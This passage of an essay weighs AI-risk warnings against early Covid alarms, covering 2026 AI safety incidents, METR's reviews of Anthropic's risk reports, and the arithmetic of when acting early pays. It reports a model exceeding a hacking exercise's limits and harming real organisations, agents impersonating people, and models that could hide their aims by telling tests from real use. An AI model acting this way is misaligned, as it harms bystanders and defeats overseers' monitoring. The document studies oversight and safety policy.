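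Safeguards can also fail unnoticed. A security blog's reading of the company's latest risk assessment, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes an eleven-month gap, which Anthropic had not noticed, in one of the filters meant to stop people using Claude for chemical or biological weapons. After finding the gap, the company revised its earlier assessment of that risk for the worse.

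Government testing can also reveal problems quickly. On 4 August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had acted outside the limits of a hacking exercise and affected real people and organisations. This happened in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately switched on internet access, as was its normal practice. It found the problem in its own tests, published it and has since changed that practice, which is roughly what Shah hoped for.

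Even with the full records, people disagreed about what had gone wrong. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts how Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later walked the letter back. By the end of August, the company was blaming poor operational security and two faults in the models themselves, which its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identifies as motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in the documents it published with earlier models, so the warning signs were on record before the break-ins, much as warnings about coronaviruses were before 2020.

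### Attention without much effect

The comparison is out of date if it means that nobody is paying attention. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, most American adults said AI is developing too fast. By then, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the incidents and the speed of progress have persuaded a number of researchers and industry leaders that the risk of losing control of AI is urgent enough to justify slowing down soon.

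Some people who worried about AI did not expect others to become so concerned. In *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, a forecaster who had followed both subjects admits to making the same mistake twice. During the pandemic, the forecaster overestimated how much lockdowns would make outcomes differ between countries. Outcomes differed less than expected because people stayed at home without orders once they read about crowded hospitals. With AI, the forecaster did not foresee that ChatGPT would alarm people who had ignored the subject and so make ambitious policies much easier to propose. A commenter called this error "sleepwalk bias", the habit of imagining that people will carry on as normal while a disaster unfolds.

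These cases count against step 3, and partly against Yudkowsky's prediction that AI would have no fire alarm. The same essay then describes a situation in which safety tests show that one company's system has become dangerous, but the release goes ahead because nobody agreed beforehand that such a result must stop it. The writer regretted that people had not started earlier on rules linking test results to an industry-wide slowdown.

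In 2026 Anthropic adopted a new version of its safety policy that drops its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't show that the risk is acceptable. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised the change, and Dario Amodei answered that the company needed the flexibility. In the same reply, which Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei listed steps that Anthropic had taken for safety to its own disadvantage, including supporting SB 53, a Californian AI law, when regulation was unpopular. The two descriptions can both be accurate, but if a company doesn't commit itself in advance, outsiders have little to rely on in an emergency.

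Anthropic circulated a draft AI safety bill in Congress, modelled on the Frontier Act. After the draft leaked in October 2026, Mowshowitz judged it stronger than the Frontier Act in some ways and weaker in others. It would also have overridden so much state law that he thought it might be no better than passing nothing. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. That standard is hard to meet in time if the harm appears only past a threshold, because until then there is little damage to show a judge. Wei Dai expected AI systems to find human allies against regulation, and here a company subject to the rules was drafting them, though it also accepted that some rules were needed.

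Public concern does not always help with the dangers that worry safety researchers. An audience member at Patel's talk predicted a backlash over jobs and the distribution of wealth that would take most of the attention without any clear plan for the larger problem. Patel thought this point important because most voters would care more about automation and their energy bills than about who first builds superintelligence. A government could respond to public anger with retraining programmes and electricity subsidies and still do nothing about an AI system that escapes its developer's control.

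AI companies can act faster than legislatures. Anthropic announced changes to its testing and security about a month after reporting its first incidents. According to Cotra, Anthropic and OpenAI both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January.

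The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the pause would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about a twentieth of the six weeks. Anthropic's smaller experiments continue during the pause and its competitors have not stopped, so this other work presumably makes up most of the lost time. One of Krakovna's commenters foresaw this difficulty in 2020, imagining several companies with similar technology, some as careful as New Zealand was with Covid and others not.

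The estimate covers only the date when dangerous capabilities arrive. Six weeks may still be enough to fix a security flaw that would have let someone steal the model. But two or three days gives legislators almost no extra time. A general slowdown would have to bind the companies that don't want one, and only governments can arrange that.

### When nothing small comes first

Shah's hope depends on small failures coming before large ones and revealing their causes. Small failures have occurred in 2026, with agents breaking into systems and impersonating people, and the damage so far appears limited. Whether such failures would also precede a catastrophe depends on the kind of catastrophe.

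Success rates on long projects can rise very suddenly. If an attack has ten steps and an AI system gets each one right half the time, the whole attack works about once in a thousand attempts. With a better model that gets each step right 90% of the time, it works about once in three. Counting completed attacks therefore gives little warning, because there are almost none until shortly before they become common. The improvement shows up earlier in records of how far each attempt got, which is a good reason for companies to publish failed and harmless incidents.

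A model that conceals its aims would leave even less evidence. If it misbehaved only when it expected to succeed, no record of good behaviour, however long, could distinguish it from a trustworthy model. A virus can't hide in this way, since an infected person tests positive whether or not the virus would benefit from staying hidden. A model could do so only if it could tell tests from real use, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

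The same report argues that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the newest models, partly because Anthropic has experience with earlier ones. This is a reasonable inference if models change gradually. But another limitation the report lists is that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger, which would make experience with one model a poor guide to the next.

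People can also draw the wrong lesson from small failures. The accidents of 2026 mostly involved agents that went too far in pursuing an assigned task. Cutting test systems off from the internet is a sensible response to these accidents, but it does nothing about a model with its own aims that already runs inside a company's network. Governments that had prepared for another SARS were in a similar position in 2020, because they expected to find the people spreading the disease by looking for people with symptoms.

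Gradual harms are likely to give much more notice. Fraud, job losses and crude cyberattacks should all grow through stages that people can measure, so Shah's reply to Krakovna is strong for these harms. It is weakest for theft of a powerful model, hidden misalignment, or an attack that only recently became possible, which are the dangers a government would most want to be warned about.

### How much outsiders can check

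Such dangers may cause no visible harm beforehand, so outsiders have to look for them by examining models and the companies' safeguards. METR did this in October 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but did neither.

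Jurkovic and colleagues thought the claim was probably right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

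If the models are safe mostly because they can't do enough damage, that safety becomes less reassuring as they improve. With a four-month doubling time, a judgement about July's models was already one doubling out of date when Anthropic made its announcement in November. Similarly, an epidemiologist in February 2020 could have truthfully said that the virus had killed very few people outside China.

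In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) warned that more misaligned behaviour of the kind already found might have gone undetected. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automated research. So outsiders can find weak arguments and missing evidence, but in most cases they have not been able to establish how dangerous the models are.

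Outside evaluators' access has improved. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In October, Anthropic gave METR's researchers the same kind of access to its systems that employees have, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026). Amodei had compared this arrangement to regulators placing supervisors inside banks.

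Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison with bank supervisors because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes, while a bank cannot send its supervisors away. He also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it examines. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works in a building that also hosts some of them. Gyges doubts that its staff would meet the legal standard of independence for accountants. METR's reviews have been critical enough to show that it doesn't simply approve what Anthropic writes, but his point about authority stands, because METR can publish a warning but can't delay a model.

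Cotra, who works at METR, thinks talk of auditing is premature. There is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and a model that scores well on a company's alignment tests may only have learned to pass them. She wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can draw their own conclusions and judge the quality of the investigation.

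That conflicts with the companies' reasons for secrecy. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the pace of Anthropic's research, saying it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This may well be sincere, since a detailed account of how a company speeds up its research would help competitors do the same. Health officials in 2020 did not have this problem, because publishing better case counts could not make the virus spread faster.

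## What earlier correct alarms prove, and when to act early

Outsiders who can't check the AI companies' evidence often judge the people giving the warnings instead. Some of those people also worried about Covid before most others did, and their admirers treat this as a reason to trust them about AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, for one, recalls a group of smart people who saw the pandemic coming. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *On "armchair epidemiology"*, makes the more careful claim that the pandemic strengthened his faith in his ability to spot people with good judgement, whether or not they were epidemiologists, and to worry when they worried. He regretted not doing this more in January and February 2020.

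The inference works only if the early warners were right about Covid because of some skill, and if the same skill helps with AI.

### What the early warners forecast

Matthew Barnett raised one of the first public alarms in the effective altruism movement in late January 2020. In *Concerning the Recent 2019-Novel Coronavirus Outbreak*, he put the chance of more than 50 million deaths within a year at over 2%. He pointed out that the virus seemed to spread during a long incubation period, that few people were immune and that no treatment existed. He also correctly expected a vaccine in about a year, though health authorities later predicted a much longer wait.

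Deaths fell far short of Barnett's threshold. The forecasting site Metaculus resolved its question on deaths before 2021, *How many people will die* (Jgalt, 2020), at 5.08 million. Barnett later wrote that he had overestimated how deadly the virus was, although the outcome alone doesn't show that a 2% forecast was wrong. Health services were missing mild cases, which made the death rate look too high. Some patients who would die had not died yet, which made it look too low, and he hadn't known that the first error was larger.

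Barnett also fitted an exponential curve to China's confirmed cases, with a doubling time of about 1.8 days. By 31 January the curve was about double the confirmed count. It would have predicted more cases than there are people on Earth by early March, when WHO had counted about 100,000. Barnett used the curve only to show that growth was fast. *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* credits the effective altruists' success to their trust in exponential trends, but this trend was useful only as a sign of danger.

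Two readers of the post, Justin and Sean, bet on how many people the virus would kill. Justin multiplied a one-in-three chance of a global pandemic by a one-in-two chance of catching the virus and a 9% chance of dying from it. That gave a random person a one-in-67 chance of death, or about 116 million deaths worldwide. Sean staked £500 against Justin's £50 that deaths within a year would stay below 11.6 million. Sean won by Metaculus's figure, but he had also wrongly thought that a severe global pandemic was becoming less likely.

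Professional epidemiologists saw that the virus would spread widely, but some overestimated how far it would get in a year. In February 2020, The Hill reported that Marc Lipsitch, a leading epidemiologist at Harvard, expected 40% to 70% of the world's population to catch it that year. In March he lowered the range to between 20% and 60% of adults, with no deadline, according to Harvard Gazette's *Hundreds of U.S. coronavirus cases may have slipped through screenings* (2020). *Estimates of global SARS-CoV-2 infection exposure, infection morbidity, and infection mortality rates* puts the share infected by the end of 2020 at about 12.6%, or roughly a billion people, which is less than a third of the low end of Lipsitch's February range. Metaculus users guessed too low. On Metaculus' *How many infections of COVID-19 will be estimated to have occurred* (2020), a question that closed in late March,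 their median forecast was 331 million infections before 2021. The answer was over a billion, about three times as many.

Superforecasters, people whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified as unusually accurate, underestimated COVID-19 case counts even a month ahead. On 20 February they gave a 3% chance that WHO would report more than 200,000 cases by 20 March. Two weeks later they still saw no reason to change this, according to the Winton Centre's *It's the ignorance, stupid*. By 13 March, when 125,288 cases had been reported, they had raised it only to 13%. The commentary in Eurasia Group's *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020) projected about 190,000 cases by assuming the recent daily increase would stay constant, though it warned that the true number could easily be higher. The count had passed 200,000 by 19 March, when Good Judgment Open resolved its question *How many total cases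 of Wuhan coronavirus (2019-nCoV) will have been reported* (2020). Epidemiologists made a similar mistake that month. *A quick and crude comparison* cites a group that forecast, on average, 20,000 US cases by a date when the country had 122,653.

The forecasts that were too high mostly left out how much people would change their behaviour. *Four Stylized Facts about COVID-19* (Atkeson, Kopecky and Zha, 2020) found that growth in daily deaths fell close to zero within 20 to 30 days of the 25th death in every country and US state it studied. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* describes how its author missed this and predicted an "incongruent" world, in which hospitals overflow with dying patients and people still go to restaurants as normal. It suggests writing out a scenario in detail, because a doubling time on its own hides such contradictions. Forecasts about AI can have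 the same gap if they extend a trend in task length for five years and assume that voters, courts and companies carry on as before.

### How early they were

*Did LessWrong call covid-19 early?*, by a user called Yarrow, found that posts on LessWrong, the main online forum of the rationalist community, expressed serious worry about Covid only in the last days of February. The forum nonetheless has a reputation for having seen the pandemic coming. By 26 January, 37% of Americans polled were already very concerned about the virus spreading in the United States. Santa Clara County, which covers most of Silicon Valley, declared a health emergency on 10 February. On 25 February the CDC, the US disease-control agency, warned that "disruption to everyday life may be severe". Jacob Falkovich's post telling people to prepare reached LessWrong three days later.

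Yarrow's check covers only one forum, so it leaves out Barnett's post, published elsewhere a month earlier, and anything people told their friends. A commenter replied that Dominic Cummings, then one of the most powerful people in the British government, credits the rationalists with convincing him that policy had to change. Yarrow doubts Cummings's account, and another commenter thought it showed only whose blogs Cummings read. By mid-March more than 200 scientists were making the same demand in an open letter.

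The computer scientist Boaz Barak ran a similar check in *Experts shmexperts* (2020). He compared what Imperial College's epidemic researchers and the economist Robin Hanson tweeted between 1 January and 14 February 2020. Before 20 January, Imperial was already posting about the virus and Hanson had not mentioned it. In early February Hanson correctly saw that it would spread widely, but Barak found nothing in his tweets that the experts hadn't already provided until Hanson proposed deliberately infecting volunteers. The comparison fits Yarrow's dates, but one institution and one contrarian are a tiny sample, and Barak admits he stopped there out of laziness.

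Gregory Lewis, a biorisk researcher with a medical background, thought that many of the effective altruists he knew were "comfortably ahead of the curve" compared with most other people, especially non-experts. But he thought that many effective altruists condemned the British government's early strategy without considering the problems it was trying to solve, and he compared them to a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. *How we failed* adds that the community was slow to relax when the evidence improved. Some members still avoided fairly safe outdoor activities after full vaccination.

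Scott Alexander's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020) has the best explanation of what the early warners did well. He argues that they didn't necessarily think a pandemic was more likely than the experts did, but reacted differently to the same probability. His example is a survey he once ran on a forum, which asked about cryonics, or freezing people's brains after death in case someone can revive them later. Frequent users, many of whom had paid for it, gave it a 12% chance of working, while a control group with no interest in it gave 15%. The frequent users thought a small chance of a very long life was worth the price. The control group thought anything under 50% probably wouldn't happen and so wasn't worth buying.

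Alexander's example from the pandemic is the journalist Kelsey Piper, whose advice was right even though her forecast was wrong. On 6 February 2020 she wrote that the virus "likely won't be a nightmare pandemic", and then told readers to stock up on food and supplies.

If he is correct, a good record on Covid is a reason to listen to someone about how to treat a 10% risk. It is a much weaker reason to accept their estimate of how soon AI will match human experts, because that depends on facts about computing and research that no one learned by following the pandemic.

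### The pandemic that never came

People remember February 2020 because the alarm proved right. A fair test of the comparison must also include alarms that came to nothing. The US government acted on one of those with the urgency that critics later wished it had shown in 2020.

In early 1976 a flu-like illness spread among recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Laboratories identified a swine flu virus similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. The Fort Dix virus had passed from person to person and infected more than 200 recruits, and people under 50 had no antibodies to it. One recruit died, according to the CDC's *1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*. Sencer and Millar (2006) describe what followed in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*. David Sencer was running the CDC at the time.

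Its advisers met on 10 March and recommended vaccinating the whole population. They had to decide quickly because manufacturers, who grew the vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs, were about to slaughter their roosters and would then have needed several months to restart production. A memo to the health secretary argued that the government could tolerate "unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". President Ford agreed, Congress provided $137 million, and the programme vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks.

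Nobody found any swine flu spreading outside the base, but doctors found what looked like an excess of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among people who had received the vaccine. That small risk would have been well worth taking during a pandemic but was hard to justify without one, and officials stopped the programme on 16 December. The *New York Times* printed an essay calling the programme a fiasco, and the next health secretary dismissed Sencer.

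Sencer and Millar still think that when lives are at stake, it is better to overreact than to underreact. The programme cost less than $500 million in 2006 money, and they call the potential cost of a pandemic "inestimable but astronomical". Sencer was defending his own decision, but the reasoning is reasonable. If the chance of a pandemic was 2%, the $137 million was worth spending if vaccination would have prevented about $7 billion of harm, ignoring the side effects. But this calculation leaves out the loss of trust. Many Americans came to believe that politics had driven the programme, and a government that has lost public trust this way will find it harder to win support for its next programme.

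The Ebola outbreak of 2014 is a less clear case. That September, the CDC's *Questions and Answers* estimated that Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015 if nothing changed, or 1.4 million after allowing for missed cases. *Projections of epidemic transmission and estimation of vaccination impact* gives a final count of 28,616 reported cases for the whole West African outbreak, about a nineteenth of the lower estimate. In 2014, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, whom Alexander praises for her early warnings about Covid, quoted a similar estimate of a million cases and complained that nobody understood exponential growth.

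The alarm may have helped to prevent what it predicted. The CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015) explains that the September figures assumed no further action, and that treatment units, home-care kits and changes in people's behaviour had since slowed the disease. But *Exploring the contribution of exposure heterogeneity* notes that the early models assumed prolonged exponential growth, and that the epidemic slowed sooner than expected, with the vast majority of people still susceptible. Nobody can say exactly how much of the gap between forecast and outcome was due to the response and how much to bad modelling. The response can't explain the gap in 1976, because there was no epidemic for the vaccine to stop.

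Selection also affects how much a correct warning reveals about the person who gave it. Suppose that half of all warners are careful, raising the alarm in 80% of real emergencies and 20% of false ones, and that the other half are alarmists who raise it every time. The chance that someone who warned about Covid is careful is then 44%, down from 50%, because alarmists never miss a real emergency. A correct warning does rule out people who never worry about anything, but identifying the alarmists requires checking what each person said about threats that faded.

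Barnett writes that Covid was the only impending disaster he had ever publicly asked people to take seriously. This is the right kind of evidence because it covers all his public warnings, not just the correct one. Few of the people who now cite their record on Covid provide similar evidence. Tufekci warned about two epidemics, one of which became a global disaster. Alexander thinks this doesn't count against her, since her point both times was that the epidemic might become one.

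### What an alarm adds to the probability

Shumer's readers might think that AI's effects still look small, as the virus did in February 2020. Nearly everything that later became enormous looked small at first, but so did nearly everything that faded. If both look equally small at the start, AI's small effects so far don't change the odds that they will become enormous. It is a mistake to dismiss AI because its effects are small, or to treat their smallness as a sign that they will grow.

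An alarm from someone who has studied the matter is better evidence, though weaker than people tend to think. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 possible emergencies are real, a base rate of 5%. People who have studied the matter raise the alarm for 80% of the real ones (40 alarms) and 20% of the other 950 (190 alarms). Of these 230 alarms, 40 are correct, so an alarm raises the probability that an emergency is real from 5% to about 17%.

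In general, the probability after an alarm is bs / (bs + (1 − b)f), where b is the base rate, s is the share of real emergencies that warners flag and f is the share of false ones. All the numbers here are illustrative, and the answer changes a great deal with them:

| Base rate | Real emergencies flagged | False ones flagged | Probability after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 20% | 17% |
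| 1% | 80% | 20% | 4% |
| 20% | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| 5% | 80% | 5% | 46% |
| 5% | 80% | 50% | 8% |

A second warner with the same record would raise the 17% to 46% if the two reached their conclusions independently. People who warn about AI mostly don't, because they read the same essays, cite the same METR chart and in many cases have worked at the same few companies. The tenth warning therefore adds much less evidence than the first.

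Nobody knows the right base rate for AI, because almost any starting estimate is possible depending on what AI is compared with. Very few new viruses cause a pandemic. Most technologies as general as electricity eventually transformed the economy, but hardly any did so within five years. The measured growth in AI capability since 2019 is therefore more useful than the alarms, and an alarm that only repeats those measurements shouldn't count as additional evidence.

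In ordinary speech, a 17% chance means that something probably won't happen. Alexander complained that journalists in 2020 reported only that a pandemic probably wouldn't happen. He thought that if they had asked their experts for a number and heard 10%, the headline should have been that there was a 10% chance of a pandemic that would devastate the world economy.

### When acting early pays

Acting early is worthwhile when the probability of the disaster, multiplied by the loss that acting would prevent, exceeds the cost of acting. Falkovich's month of dry food and disinfectant wipes cost about $100. At a probability of 17%, the supplies are worth buying for anyone who expects them to prevent at least $590 of harm if the disaster happens. At the superforecasters' 3%, they would have to prevent about $3,300 of harm, which is still not much for a household that might be stuck at home with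 a sick parent.

Masks passed the same test in February 2020, although their benefit was less certain than that of food. The CDC had advised the public against them for years because there were few good trials, and Alexander thinks it treated "not proven" as "doesn't work". He compares this to a 2003 joke paper which pointed out that nobody had tested parachutes in a randomised trial. His rough guess was an 80% chance that masks helped. Combined with a 10% chance of a pandemic, that gives a mask an 8% chance of being useful, and a piece of cloth costs almost nothing. Medical masks were different because hospitals needed them and shops in New York had already sold out in January, so many people buying them at once could leave hospitals short.

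The case for acting early is strongest when nobody can undo the loss. A government that closes schools unnecessarily can reopen them, but it can't bring back people who died because it waited too long. If an AI system killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake, so trial and error wouldn't work.

However, if the possible loss is treated as unlimited, even a one-in-a-billion chance of it justifies any sacrifice. The same reasoning supports opposite policies equally well. One person could demand a halt to AI because it might kill everyone, and another could demand faster progress because AI might prevent some other extinction. The argument is useful only when there is some evidence for the probability and some reason to think the proposed action would lower it.

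The case for waiting is that evidence arrives in the meantime. One of the CDC's advisers in 1976 wanted to make the vaccine and store it until the virus spread. That would have cost nearly as much, but nobody would have developed Guillain-Barré syndrome from the vaccine while it was in storage.

A small calculation shows when waiting is better. Suppose that a disaster has a 17% chance and would do 100 units of harm, and that acting now costs 10 and prevents all of it. Acting now is worth 17 − 10, or 7 units on average. A government that waits a year and then knows for certain pays the 10 only if the danger is real, but by then it may be able to prevent only part of the harm:

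| Harm still preventable after a year | Average value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 11.9 | Wait |
| 50 | 6.8 | Almost even |
| 20 | 1.7 | Act now |

Preparing while waiting is often better than acting at once or waiting without preparing. If spending 1 unit now would raise the harm still preventable after a year from 20 to 80, preparing and waiting is worth 10.9, compared with 7 for acting at once and 1.7 for waiting without preparing.

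But preparation has to include everything that takes time. Officials in 1976 reasonably feared that the disease would outrun any vaccination campaign that started late. Their programme took ten weeks to vaccinate 45 million people. A virus that spread as fast as Covid did in Europe would double 23 times in ten weeks, so stockpiled vaccine would have been little use without a way to deliver it much faster. The calculation also assumes that a year of waiting brings certainty, but a government might wait a year and learn nothing about a danger such as a model that hides its aims.

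### From saving money to halting development

The proposals that people attach to the February 2020 comparison differ enormously in cost, and agreement about them falls as the cost rises:

| Response | Cost of doing it early | If the alarm proves false | Agreement that it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning the tools | About $20 a month and an hour a day | The skill is still useful at work, though it dates quickly | Broad for careers, but it does nothing about dangerous AI |
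| Saving money | Less spending now | The saver still has the money | Broad, for one household |
| Safety research | Researchers' time and computing power | Some results still make AI more reliable | Fairly broad, with disputes about which research |
| Reporting rules for AI companies | Staff time, and some secrets that rivals could use | Legislators can repeal them | Moderate |
| A halt in development | Delayed benefits, large financial losses and a system of enforcement | Companies can restart, but can't recover the lost time | Little |

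Learning the tools takes more time than it seems, since an hour a day adds up to about nine working weeks a year. It makes sense mainly for people whose jobs already involve a screen and, like saving money, it protects only the person who does it.

Safety research is worth starting before the danger is certain, because no amount of money can compress ten years of research into one. The main doubt is whether methods that work on today's models will work on much more capable ones. If they don't, some of the early work is wasted, but the loss is small compared with what companies spend building the models.

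Unlike the other responses, reporting rules make waiting more valuable, because a government that learns promptly about break-ins, failed safeguards and unreleased models has a better chance of knowing after a year whether the alarm was real. The rules are also easy to repeal. Critics worry that small companies can't afford the paperwork and that disclosures would help competitors catch up. Those are reasons to write the rules carefully, but the drawbacks would have to be very large to outweigh better information about a 17% chance of disaster.

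A halt is much harder to judge. Supporters can point to the last row of the calculation about waiting. If AI is doubling every few months and the loss would be permanent, hardly any of the harm may be preventable by the time everyone agrees, and acting now is right even at 17%. They can add that people could end a needless halt whenever they chose, but could not reverse extinction.

Opponents answer that the lost time is permanent for some people too, such as patients who die before AI finds them a treatment. They also doubt that a halt would prevent the harm, whereas the calculation assumed it would prevent all 100 units. If a halt binds only the careful companies and prevents 30 units, it saves 5.1 on average and loses 10, so it passes the test only if the probability is above a third. The loss could also be far more than 10. The 2026 debate over pausing is largely about how much harm a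 halt would prevent and how much would be lost by halting, and we can't estimate either from the pandemic.

Governments could prepare for a halt without starting one, as the dissenting adviser wanted to do with the vaccine. They would pass the law, train the inspectors and agree with other countries on the test result that would trigger the halt, but let development continue until a test gave that result. This would sacrifice much less than halting now and prevent more harm than waiting unprepared. It depends on tests that can detect the danger in time, and in October 2026 METR was not confident that Anthropic's could.
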